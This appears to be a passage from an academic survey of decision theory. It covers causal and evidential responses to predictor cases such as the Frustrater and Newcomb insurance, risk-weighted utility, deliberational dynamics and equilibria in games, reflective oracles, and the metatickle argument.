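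Solomon argues that causal decision theorists should reject the comparison of averages. To expect less than $40 from box A, one has to use credences conditional on taking box A, and causal decision theorists already refuse to let these guide their choice in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent, but it leaves them with a weaker defense than they have in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that taking one box would have been worse, but someone who takes box A can't say this about taking the envelope. She can say only that one of the boxes, probably the one she didn't take, was worth more than the envelope.

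Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, judges a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made a whole population follow it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how much people's decision theory affects the prediction. Suppose that converting everyone from evidential to causal decision theory would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by Δ. Causal decision theory does better if Δ is less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. If the predictor relied only on age and education, Δ would be zero and the converts would gain $1,000 each.

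The same test gives different results for different versions of the Frustrater. Suppose everybody takes the envelope and the Frustrater has predicted this from facts that a change of theory wouldn't alter. If they all switched to taking boxes, they would get $50 each instead of $40. If his predictions instead changed along with their choices, they would average $7.50. So the low average among people who take boxes doesn't by itself show that taking boxes makes people poorer.

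That helps the causal decision theorist less in the second version, where following the theory makes people poorer on average. He can still reply, as two-boxers do about one-boxing, that it pays to train people to take the envelope, even though each of them will then pass up $10 that is probably there. Average winnings determine what to do in front of the boxes only if one already thinks that V, or the value of the whole policy, should guide the choice.

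### A risk-averse causal theory

Solomon thinks that the envelope is attractive because it is a sure thing and people dislike risk, and that this has little to do with prediction. He therefore evaluates the Frustrater with a causal version of a theory that Lara Buchak developed for risk-averse agents.

In Buchak's theory, an agent values an act by starting with its worst possible outcome and adding each successive improvement, weighted by r(p). Here p is her probability of doing at least that well, and the function r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Solomon uses r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain good outcomes. This allows for aversion to risk in utility itself, beyond any aversion to monetary risk that arises because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

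The worst result of taking box A is 0. She gets at least 50 if the Frustrater predicted either box B or the envelope, and 100 if he predicted box B. So:

risk-weighted value of box A = 50 × r(b + e) + 50 × r(b)

With credence one half that he predicted the envelope and one quarter for each box, this is 50 × 0.5625 + 50 × 0.0625, or 31.25. Box B is worth the same. The envelope is still worth 40, so it is now the best option.

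Risk-aversion also changes where deliberation ends. As the agent becomes more confident that she will take a box, the boxes look riskier and the envelope looks better. But if she becomes more confident that she will take the envelope, the boxes look better because she expects $50 in each. With a 90% reliable Frustrater who spreads his errors evenly, the three acts tie when her credence is about 0.85 that she will take the envelope and 0.07 for each box.

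A causal decision theorist can use this result whether or not it is rational to be averse to risk in utility. If it is, she can adopt Buchak's theory and may take the envelope. If it isn't, she can dismiss the intuition about the envelope along with the older examples that led people to question expected utility, such as the Allais preferences, which Solomon cites. Many people prefer a certain gain of 1 to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 10% chance of 2 to an 11% chance of 1. No assignment of utilities to the prizes gives the preferred option the higher expected utility in both cases, but Buchak's theory allows both preferences when r(p) = p².

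The same function changes the result in Egan's button case. In Solomon's version, pressing is worth 100 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is. If his credence that he is one is 0.05, the ordinary U of pressing is 45, but its risk-weighted value is −7.25. A risk-averse Paul who is certain that he will refrain therefore still prefers to refrain, so his problem has a ratifiable act after all.

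Solomon's agent may take any of the three options at equilibrium, so he doesn't claim that the envelope is always required. He says that she will take it about 85% of the time if her final credences are read as a mixed strategy, but that the credences don't constrain her choice if she simply picks among tied options.

His explanation also depends heavily on the amount in the envelope. With r(p) = p², at least one box is worth 25 or more at every credence. If the envelope contained $20, it would never look best to this agent, even though people who take boxes average only $7.50. Anyone who still wants the envelope at $20 must be more averse to risk than this agent, or have a reason other than risk.

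The theory also does little to help the buyer in the adversarial offer. Buying a box has a risk-weighted value of −1 + 3 × r(p), where p is his credence that it contains money. With r(p) = p², this value is zero when p is about 0.58. If the seller spreads her errors evenly, then in the only equilibrium the buyer has a credence of about 0.05 that he will buy nothing. If he acts with those probabilities, he buys a box about 95% of the time and still loses money on average.

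As Solomon says, risk-aversion makes no difference in Dicing with Death. The man can die whichever option he takes, and at the even split a free coin has the same risk-weighted value as either city. If the coin costs 1, it is worse by exactly 1 whatever his attitude to risk. Solomon regards this limit as a virtue, because an appeal to risk shouldn't explain cases where no option is safer than the others. But Solomon then needs a different answer to Ahmed.

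### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

An agent who can foresee these losses may pay to escape them. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage to their offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she proposes to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that otherwise he will buy a box on Tuesday and should expect to lose 25 cents, so he pays. He is now certain to be 20 cents poorer than if he had refused both offers.

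He pays because causal decision theory treats present and future choices differently. On Tuesday, he will evaluate each box with his unconditional credences. On Monday, Tuesday's purchase is an event to forecast, so he uses his credence that a box contains money given that he buys it. An evidential decision theorist who expected to become a causal one overnight would pay too, so any fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

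*Frustration and Delay* describes a similar case in which the agent declines a gift. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already been used to predict which box she will ultimately take. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. If the million is in the box she was predicted not to take, one box now seems to her to be worth at least half a million dollars. The box she would choose in five minutes seems almost worthless, because it will probably be empty. So she turns down the $1,000 and gains nothing by it.

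Solomon also discusses Spencer's Two Rooms case, in which the agent can enter a room that pays $35 or a room where she will face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral causal decision theorist expects to take a box in the second room, so she chooses the $35, even though she could have entered the second room and taken the $40 envelope. Solomon replies that a risk-averse agent will take the envelope, so she can enter the second room expecting $40.

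His equilibrium doesn't support this. If she takes the envelope with probability 0.85 and otherwise takes a box, she has about a 13% chance of getting nothing. With r(p) = p², the second room is then worth about 40 × 0.87² to her, or roughly 30, so she still prefers the $35. She can't raise the room's value by becoming certain that she will take the envelope, because each box would then have a risk-weighted value of about 45 and she would want to take one.

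### Boxes that beat one another in turn

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* gives a sequential case in which the agent pays money and gets nothing in return. Three boxes, A, B and C, stand in a circle. A predictor predicted which box the agent would end up with. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next box around the circle, and put a bill charging the agent $100 in the one after that. His predictions are 80% reliable, with the errors split evenly between the other two boxes.

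If all three boxes are available, the agent reaches equilibrium with a credence of one third in each, and each is worth 0. But suppose she has told an assistant to fetch box A, and the assistant now offers to fetch B instead for $60. C is no longer available. If x is her credence that she will end up with A, then:

U(keep A) = 70x − 70

U(switch to B) = 70x − 60

Switching is better by $10 at every credence, so she pays. She could have asked for B at the start and paid nothing. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help her, because the assistant will make a corresponding offer whichever box she names first. After switching, she breaks even on the contents on average, but she has lost the $60.

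Every version of causal decision theory considered so far requires her to switch, because neither choice undermines itself. Gallow accepts this, although he favours a theory that differs from the orthodox one in other cases. He also agrees that she can't blame her surroundings, because someone indifferent between any two of the boxes would face the same predictor, refuse the offer and keep the $60.

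Her preferences go in a circle, which is part of the oddity. She must take B if offered only A and B, C if offered only B and C, and A if offered only C and A. Yet when all three are available, at least one must be permissible unless the problem is a dilemma. This seems to violate the principle that adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. Gallow answers that an option that completes a circle of preferences isn't irrelevant, since it gives the agent a new reason to compare the original two differently. He admits that this answer doesn't address the $60.

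His first point about the money is that evidential decision theorists have the same kind of trouble. In his example, an agent chooses for an orphan, Oliver, in a small version of Newcomb's problem, and Oliver can see into the boxes. If she lets him tell her what they contain, she will take the box that always contains $10 more, which is worth $20 to her by V. If she stays ignorant, she will take the other box, which is worth $90 by the same measure. She would therefore take $60 from Oliver to keep him quiet, although she cares only about his welfare.

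Gallow puts more weight on a comparison with the tragedy of the commons, where people who each act rationally ruin a shared resource. An agent who can't bind her future self is like a group whose members act one after another and can't coordinate. Her first self picks a box, her second self does the best it can from there, and together they waste $60. If she could make a plan and rationality required her to keep to it, she would avoid the loss. But causal and evidential decision theorists can each accept or reject that view of planning, so it doesn't favour either theory.

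This is a reasonable defence of the agent with the assistant. It also applies to the buyer on Monday, who pays because he can't control what he will do on Tuesday. But it doesn't apply to Tuesday's purchase or to taking a box from the Frustrater, because each involves only one choice, and the agent can't blame that choice on another self.

### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed devised another two-stage problem in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, analyses in detail. In the first stage, the agent takes one box or two. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. In the second stage, before seeing the contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses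 $25. The totals are:

| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, taking one box and betting "right" is $50 worse than taking two and betting "wrong", and taking two and betting "right" is $50 worse than taking one and betting "wrong". So an agent who uses U to compare whole plans will never choose to bet "right".

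But suppose the predictor is 80% reliable. Once the agent has taken one box or two, betting "right" is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting "wrong" is worth −$5. Applied one stage at a time, causal decision theory always leads to a plan that it would reject if applied to whole plans. Ahmed wanted to defend one-boxers against the complaint that they could have done better whatever the prediction was. In this problem, the same complaint applies to causal decision theorists.

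Deliberation doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose first that the agent compares whole plans. Taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $75 for certain. Taking two boxes and betting "wrong" is worth 200p − 25 dollars, where p is the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. The second plan is better when p is above one half, but p falls as the agent leans towards that plan. The two plans tie at p = ½, which, with a reliable predictor, requires the agent to have credence one half that they will take one box. The equilibrium mixed strategy is therefore to take one box with probability one half and always bet "wrong". If the transparent box contained $40 instead of nothing, the probability of taking one box would fall to one sixth.

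An agent who reaches this equilibrium still won't carry out the plan, because after taking one box or two, he will think the prediction was probably right and bet accordingly.

An agent who foresees that he will bet "right" has to compare only the two plans that end that way, and one-boxing is better when p is above one half. Each choice is now self-reinforcing, as with the benevolent predictor, so his starting credence determines which one he settles on. He expects $85 if he ends up certain of taking one box and $25 if he ends up certain of taking two. In both cases, another plan would have paid him $50 more.

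Neal argues that no ordinary predictor could create this problem. He imagines an agent who can press a button to switch his provisional choice between one box and two, with a timer that will stop at an unknown moment within the last ten minutes. An agent who compares whole plans will keep pressing the button, and his final choice will depend on exactly when he last pressed it. If nobody can predict that, his choice is independent of the prediction. At p = ½, the predictor is then right about him only half the time, which contradicts the assumption that she is more than 75% reliable. To do better, she would have to simulate his thoughts in detail.

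If she did simulate them, Neal thinks the agent couldn't tell whether he was the real participant or the simulation. His choice might then cause the prediction, which changes the payoffs that matter to U. If he gives equal credence to each possibility, then on Neal's figures taking one box and betting "right" becomes ratifiable and is worth close to $125. The other equilibrium, in Ahmed's version, is to bet "wrong" and take one box with probability three quarters and two boxes with probability one quarter. It is unstable and worth $87.50. Neal chooses the first equilibrium, which agrees with V at both stages.

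This may remove Newcomb insurance as a practical worry, but only for agents who vacillate until the end. An agent who notices that two plans tie and then always picks the same one is predictable without any simulation. Neal's argument is weaker still against the adversarial offer, where the seller profits from any accuracy above one half, so the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if following causal decision theory requires this, then a deterministic computer program whose code the seller knows can't follow it. They find that unacceptable, since such a program could calculate U and choose the act with the highest value.

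## Several agents who predict one another

Newcomb's predictor, Death and the Frustrater all finish predicting before the agent starts to think, but an opponent in a game usually hasn't finished by then. For example, while the fugitive in Damascus works out where a human pursuer will go, the pursuer is working out where the fugitive will go, and each prediction depends on the other.

### Joint deliberation

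The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player has a strategy and no player could do better by switching while the others keep theirs. A strategy is either a single act or a mixture that gives each act some probability.

Suppose Ann and Bob are each choosing a concert. They want to go to the same one, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

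| | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to Bach is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third, mixed equilibrium, Ann goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 1/3, which makes each indifferent between the concerts.

Skyrms extends his model to games by treating the other players' acts as the states. Each player starts with act credences and revises them by a rule that seeks the good. The players' starting credences and rules are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. After each round, Ann can therefore repeat Bob's calculation and adopt the resulting act credences as her forecast of what he will do. Bob does the same for Ann. Skyrms calls this updating by emulation.

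Pacuit works through a first round for these payoffs, using the Nash rule with k = 10. Ann starts with credence 0.2 that she will go to Bach, and Bob with credence 0.4 that he will. Bach is worth 0.8 to Ann and Stravinsky 0.6, so her credence in Bach rises to 0.213. Bob's falls to 0.379, because Stravinsky is worth 1.6 to him and Bach only 0.2. If they continue, Ann's credence in Bach rises to 0.228 over four rounds. By then Bob's has fallen below 1/3, so Stravinsky looks better to Ann too, and both eventually become certain that they will go to Stravinsky.

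Skyrms's main result about games is that, under these conditions, the players are all at deliberational equilibria if and only if their act credences, read as mixed strategies, form a Nash equilibrium. Because of emulation, Ann's credences about Bob's acts are the same as Bob's own act credences. At a deliberational equilibrium, every act to which Ann gives positive credence has maximal U given those credences, so her mixture is a best reply to his. The same holds for Bob, and reversing the argument proves the converse.

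The common-knowledge assumption ensures that the players forecast the same process. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus consider players who each run the whole deliberation privately, from their own guesses about everyone's starting point. If such a player's credences converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, but another player's may converge to a different one. Ann might become certain that both will go to Bach while Bob becomes certain that both will go to Stravinsky. Each then makes a best reply to a false forecast, and both get 0. Spohn and colleagues point out that the players can avoid this without full common knowledge, as long as their guesses happen to lead them to the same equilibrium.

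### Which equilibrium the players reach

When a game has several Nash equilibria, deliberation can determine which one the players reach. Harper gives an example in which the first player may comply with a threat or defy it, and the second may carry out the threat or back down.

| | Carry out the threat | Back down |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Defy | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the first player complies with a threat that the second would carry out if defied. This equilibrium looks unreasonable because carrying out the threat would leave the second player 0.5 worse off. Darwin deliberators who start from credences of one half end at the other pure equilibrium, where the first player defies the threat and the second backs down.

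Harper overstates the case in claiming that the first player will end up defying and the second backing down from any start that leaves some credence in backing down. Suppose the first player starts with credence 0.5 in defying and the second with credence 0.1 in backing down. Defying then looks bad, so the first player's credence in it collapses within a few rounds, and the first player complies. Backing down is better than carrying out the threat only to the extent that the first player might defy, so the second player's credence in backing down rises only to about 0.16.

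A different rule gives the result Harper wants. In what Skyrms calls inductive deliberation, the players treat each round as a trial and count the act that currently looks best as the one performed. In the simplest version, a player's credence in an act that has come out best n times in N rounds is (n + 1)/(N + m), where m is the number of acts. The credence in defying now shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. Backing down therefore comes out best in every round, the credence in it approaches 1, and the first player eventually defies. Harper reports Skyrms's general theorem that inductive players who begin with some credence in every act can converge only to Nash equilibria, and only to ones that give no probability to weakly dominated acts. (An act is weakly dominated if some other act is never worse and sometimes better.)

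The starting credences can still lead players to a poor equilibrium. In a game that Harper takes from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, the first player can end the game by taking a safe payoff, or can choose left or right. If the game continues, the second player chooses left or right without seeing which the first player picked.

| | Second plays left | Second plays right |
|---|---|---|
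| Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First plays left | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| First plays right | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

If all credences start out equal, the first player values left and right at 0.5 and the safe act at 1. Left and right remain tied, so the first player's credences in them stay equal and the second player stays indifferent. The first player becomes certain of the safe act and gets 1. Harper thinks rational players would both play left. Playing right makes no sense for the first player, because the second player's best reply to it leaves the first with −1. So if the second player sees that the first has turned down the safe payoff, the second should infer that the first has played left, and reply with left.

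The Nash, Darwin and inductive rules all fail to reach this outcome from equal starting credences. Harper concludes that the theory needs an account of which starting credences are reasonable. If the players must arrive at those credences by reasoning about the game, much of the selection happens before deliberation begins.

### Matching pennies

Skyrms's result identifies the points where joint deliberation can stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the players will reach one. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann gets 1 if they match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Suppose Ann has credence x that she will choose heads, and Bob has credence y that he will. Then heads is worth y to Ann and tails is worth 1 − y, while heads is worth 1 − x to Bob and tails is worth x. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 1/2.

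Take first the simplest continuous form of the Darwin rule, which leaves out the division by SQ, so that each act credence changes at the rate p(A) × (U(A) − SQ). Then:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

Consider the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is largest when both credences are one half. Its growth rate is

(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + (1 − 2y)(1 − 2x) = 0

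The product therefore never changes, and the pair of credences moves around a closed loop forever. When Ann leans towards heads, Bob begins to lean towards tails. That draws Ann towards tails, which draws Bob towards heads, and so on. Two players can circle like this with only two acts each, because two credences can vary, whereas a single agent facing a predictor needs three acts.

The closed loop is a borderline case, as it is in rock-paper-scissors when gains equal losses. For a single agent, dividing by SQ changed only the speed of deliberation. Here each player has a different SQ, so dividing by it speeds up whichever player currently expects to win less. The product then rises slightly on each circuit, and the credences spiral very slowly towards equilibrium. They need about 24 circuits to halve their distance from it if they start 0.1 away, and about 2,400 if they start 0.01 away.

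Deliberating in rounds reverses the result. Let u and v be the logarithms of Ann's and Bob's odds on heads. The Darwin rule multiplies Ann's odds by y/(1 − y) and Bob's by (1 − x)/x, so:

new u = u + v

new v = v − u

Each round doubles u² + v², so the players move away from the equilibrium unless they start there. If Ann starts at 0.6 and Bob at 0.5, then after eight rounds Ann is at 0.9985 and Bob is back at 0.5. The continuous Nash rule instead takes both players to 0.5. So even in matching pennies, which is about the simplest game of pure conflict, whether deliberators reach the only equilibrium depends on details of the rule that have nothing to do with the game.

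### Correlated equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are statistically independent. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a more general kind of equilibrium that allows them to be correlated. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of acts at random from a known joint distribution p and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, on hearing their part, would prefer to do something else. For every act a that the mediator might name, and every alternative a′:

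Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × u(a′, b)

The sums run over the other player's acts b. Both sides use the same conditional credences, so this is the causal test for ratifiability, with the other player's acts as the states.

Chicken shows what correlation can achieve. Two drivers approach each other, and each may swerve or go straight.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
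| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 5 | 0 |

If a driver has credence y that the other will swerve, swerving is worth 1 + 2y and going straight is worth 5y. The two are equal at y = 1/3, so in one Nash equilibrium each driver swerves with probability 1/3, which is worth 5/3 to each. A traffic light could instead show red to one driver and green to the other, with each driver equally likely to get red. If drivers swerve on red and go straight on green, neither has a reason to disobey, and each averages 3.

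Deliberators can reach this equilibrium if their starting credences depend a little on the colour they see. Suppose each driver begins with credence 0.4 that they will swerve if they see red and 0.3 if they see green. The driver who sees green values going straight at 2 and swerving at 1.8, so they become more inclined to go straight. The driver who sees red values swerving at 1.6 and going straight at 1.5, so they become more inclined to swerve. Each driver's change gives the other more reason to continue in the same direction, until both obey the light.

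A mediator who speaks to the players privately can sometimes do better than a traffic light, whose signals everyone can see. Spohn (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, uses Aumann's payoffs for Chicken, which are 6 if both swerve, 2 for swerving alone, 7 for going straight alone and 0 for a crash. A traffic light would give each driver 4.5 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator tells both to swerve half the time, and otherwise tells one at random to go straight and the other to swerve. Each driver then gets 5.25 on average. A driver told to swerve has credence 2/3 that the other will swerve too, so obeying and disobeying are equally good.

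Skyrms's theorem still applies when players receive private messages, if one treats each player's options as plans for responding to those messages. The Nash equilibria of that larger game correspond to correlated equilibria of the original one. Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf developed the connection in *Deliberational Correlated Equilibria* (1993). In *Learning and Coordination*, Vanderschraaf later defended correlated equilibrium as the more general solution for games and suggested a new analysis of convention. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) extends this analysis to coarse correlated equilibria, where players need only prefer following the mediator to ignoring it before they hear its message.

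### Deliberating against an exact twin

Lights and mediators correlate the players' acts by giving them something to observe, but the acts of psychological twins are correlated without any signal. Suppose an agent's twin goes through the same deliberation, so that the twin's act credences always equal the agent's own. Then the agent's credence that it will do an act is also its credence that the twin will do it.

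In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let each twin get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If x is the agent's credence that it will cooperate:

U(cooperate) = 3x

U(defect) = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

The expected payoff of defecting is 1 + x higher than that of cooperating, where x is the agent's credence that it will cooperate, so defecting is better at every credence. The difference is largest when the agent is nearly sure it will cooperate, because it then expects its twin to cooperate too. Under the Darwin rule, a twin who starts with a credence of one half in cooperating has credences of 0.33, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01 after the next four rounds. Both twins end up defecting and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This is Newcomb's problem again, and the argument from average winnings applies in the same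 way.

Chicken is harder for the causal theory, because neither act is ratifiable for an agent playing against its twin. An agent sure of swerving expects its twin to swerve too and would rather go straight, while an agent sure of going straight expects a crash and would rather swerve. The only equilibrium is a credence of 1/3 in swerving, where both acts have a U of 5/3.

But if the twins always do the same thing, they can't average 5/3. A third of the time both swerve and get 3 each, and the rest of the time they crash and get 0, so the average is 1.

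| How the twins' indecision ends | Both swerve | Exactly one swerves | Crash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 5/3 |
| Always alike | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The figure of 5/3 includes the cases where only one twin swerves. These cases have an average payoff of 3, but they never happen to twins who always match. U includes them because it uses unconditional credences. As with Plommer's mixed decisions, averaging the two acts' values can overstate what an undecided agent will get.

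The correct row of the table depends on how the twins break the tie. If each twin breaks it randomly and independently, 5/3 is the correct forecast. If they are copies that respond identically to everything, whatever tips one will tip the other, and 1 is correct. Skyrms's dynamics describe both pairs with the same equations. In either case, the twins would do best if both always swerved, getting 3 each, but deliberation leads away from that because each would see a chance to get 5.

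### Dependency equilibria

Spohn's alternative is designed to let such players cooperate. It begins with the same kind of joint distribution as a correlated equilibrium, but each player evaluates each act with the credences conditional on that act:

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if this holds for both players, for every act a with positive probability and every alternative a′. The only change from Aumann's condition is the a′ in the last conditional credence, but this replaces a comparison of U with a comparison of V. (If a′ has probability zero, Spohn defines its conditional credences as limits of distributions in which every pair of acts has some probability.)

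Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player is practically certain that both will cooperate, but thinks that if they defected, the other would turn out to have defected too. Cooperating has a V of 3 and defecting a V of 1. The dependence needn't be perfect. The same payoffs also allow a dependency equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1/2, and the probability that one cooperates is 5/7 given that the other cooperates and 2/7 given that the other defects. Both acts then have a V of 15/7, or about 2.14. In Chicken, both drivers swerving is an equilibrium too.

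Spohn expects the objection that his players must think their choices cause each other. He answers that correlated choices can have a common cause. An agent's act results from a state of mind, and two people's states of mind can develop together. Spohn and colleagues give the example of the two prisoners, who had long committed crimes together before the police put them in separate cells.

This answers the charge of believing in magic, but it doesn't show that the prisoners should cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole story about their shared past and still reason like a two-boxer. Spohn claims that one-boxing can be defended from a causal point of view by modelling the agent's decision situation as a cause of the act. On this account, players can maintain the entanglement or break it, and those who break it defect. But at every point where a player could choose whether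 to maintain or break it, defecting looks better by U.

Spohn also compares his proposal with the simpler "mirror principle", on which people in the same situation act the same way, so two prisoners need only compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. He agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument is too quick. Mutual defection also satisfies the principle, and the argument does not obviously apply when the players' situations differ.

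Spohn and colleagues later adapted Skyrms's dynamics to these equilibria by having players adjust their credences according to V. If deliberation settles, it settles at a dependency equilibrium, though again it may not settle. They warn that rules which adjust each player's act credences separately can gradually erode the dependence between them, so they propose a rule that adjusts the credences in pairs of acts. Players could form such credences by tallying which acts occur together, whereas ordinary inductive deliberators count each player's acts separately.

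Allowing dependence also adds bad equilibria. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low" and nothing if they differ. If each player is certain that the other will do the opposite, whichever act they choose, both acts have a V of 0 and neither player has a reason to change. Spohn and colleagues suggest that players might rule out any equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for everyone, which would leave "high" here and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They leave open the general problem of selecting an equilibrium, and say it looks even more pressing than it does for Nash equilibria.

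### Programs that reason about one another

Skyrms's players predict each other by working through each other's calculations one round at a time. Suppose instead that two deterministic programs play matching pennies, and each has the other's code and tries to predict the other's final choice. The first program can't predictably choose either heads or tails, because the second would exploit that choice and the first would predict this. If each program tries to make its prediction by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

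In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid this by giving the programs access to an oracle. This is an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a particular program, which outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

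Letting the oracle answer randomly when the probability exactly equals the threshold removes the paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle gives acceptable answers to all such questions at once.

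An agent with two acts can use the oracle to follow causal decision theory:

1. It works out what would happen if its own output were 1, and if it were 0, leaving every other program in the world as it is.
2. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which on average exceeds one half exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility.
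3. It asks the oracle whether that program outputs 1 with probability above one half, and does act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no.

If several such agents play a game, their probabilities of acting form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions acceptably. All the randomness in a mixed equilibrium comes from the oracle's answers to questions about ties, not from the agents. The agents don't deliberate in rounds, so their probabilities can't overshoot or cycle. In this they resemble Arntzenius's ideal reasoner, who is at equilibrium from the start.

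The result also applies to the twins in Chicken. If both drivers run the same program and ask the oracle the same question, it must give both the same probability of swerving, and the only acceptable probability is 1/3. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even for the same question, so the twins average a payoff of 5/3. They would average 1 if both received the same random answer.

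For any Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, so reflective oracles don't select among equilibria. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* gives the example of a program that queries an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability at least one half, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes. The oracle can consistently answer yes always, never or half the time. The same post describes a modified oracle whose answers correspond to correlated equilibria. This version allows any mixture of reflective oracles but still doesn't favour any of them.

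Agents also need to consult the same oracle, much as Skyrms's players need common knowledge of where they start. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that a computation can approximate some of these oracles in the limit, but says the assumption that all players use the same one is hard to justify. Suppose two drivers have different programs, and the first consults an oracle according to which the second swerves, while the second consults an oracle according to which the first swerves. Both go straight and crash, although each oracle by itself describes a Nash equilibrium.

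## Whether deliberation brings evidential decision theory to two-boxing

An agent that follows evidential decision theory can also deliberate in rounds, raising its credence in whichever act has the higher V. If its conditional credences stay fixed in Newcomb's problem with the 90% reliable predictor, V favours one-boxing however the agent leans, so the agent becomes certain that it will take one box. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that the conditional credences shouldn't stay fixed in an agent that reflects. On their view, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, and V then favours two-boxing, as U does.

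The correlation has to become very weak for this to happen. Let M be the proposition that the million is in the opaque box. Then:

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(M | one box)

V(two boxes) = 1,000,000 × P(M | two boxes) + 1,000

Two-boxing has the higher V only if P(M | one box) exceeds P(M | two boxes) by less than 0.001. With the 90% reliable predictor, this gap starts at 0.8.

### The metatickle argument

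The statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously the now-discredited hypothesis that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer and that a gene inclines people to both. Jeffrey works through an example of this in his chapter *Decision*. Among people with the bad version of the gene, 90% smoke and 20% get cancer. Among people with the good version, 50% smoke and 1% get cancer. A smoker with credence 0.3 that he has the bad version has credence 0.093 that he will get cancer if he continues and 0.025 if he quits. On Jeffrey's utilities, quitting has the higher V by 1.8.

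Suppose the smoker now learns which version of the gene he has. His credence in cancer becomes 0.2 if he has the bad version and 0.01 if he has the good one, whether he continues or quits. Continuing then has the higher V, by 4.2 with the bad version and 4.96 with the good one. Philosophers say that knowledge of the gene "screens off" the act from the cancer, because once he knows his version, the act gives him no further evidence about cancer.

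Eells thought that a reflective agent could do without the genetic test. If a tickle in your little finger reliably told you that the million was in the box, the tickle would screen off your act from the prediction. Such tickles are rare, but Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a metatickle, a proposition T that describes its own beliefs and desires. As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

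1. Some feature C of the agent influences both its act and the prediction.
2. C can influence a rational agent's act only through its beliefs and desires. So, given T, the act is equally probable with or without C: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence is symmetric. So, given T, the act is no evidence about C.
4. The act was evidence about the prediction only because it was evidence about C. Therefore P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

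An agent that knows T has already taken it into account, so its credence in each state S does not depend on the act A, and P(S | A) = P(S). Substituting P(S) for P(S | A) in the formula for V gives the formula for U, so both favour two-boxing by $1,000 in Newcomb's problem.

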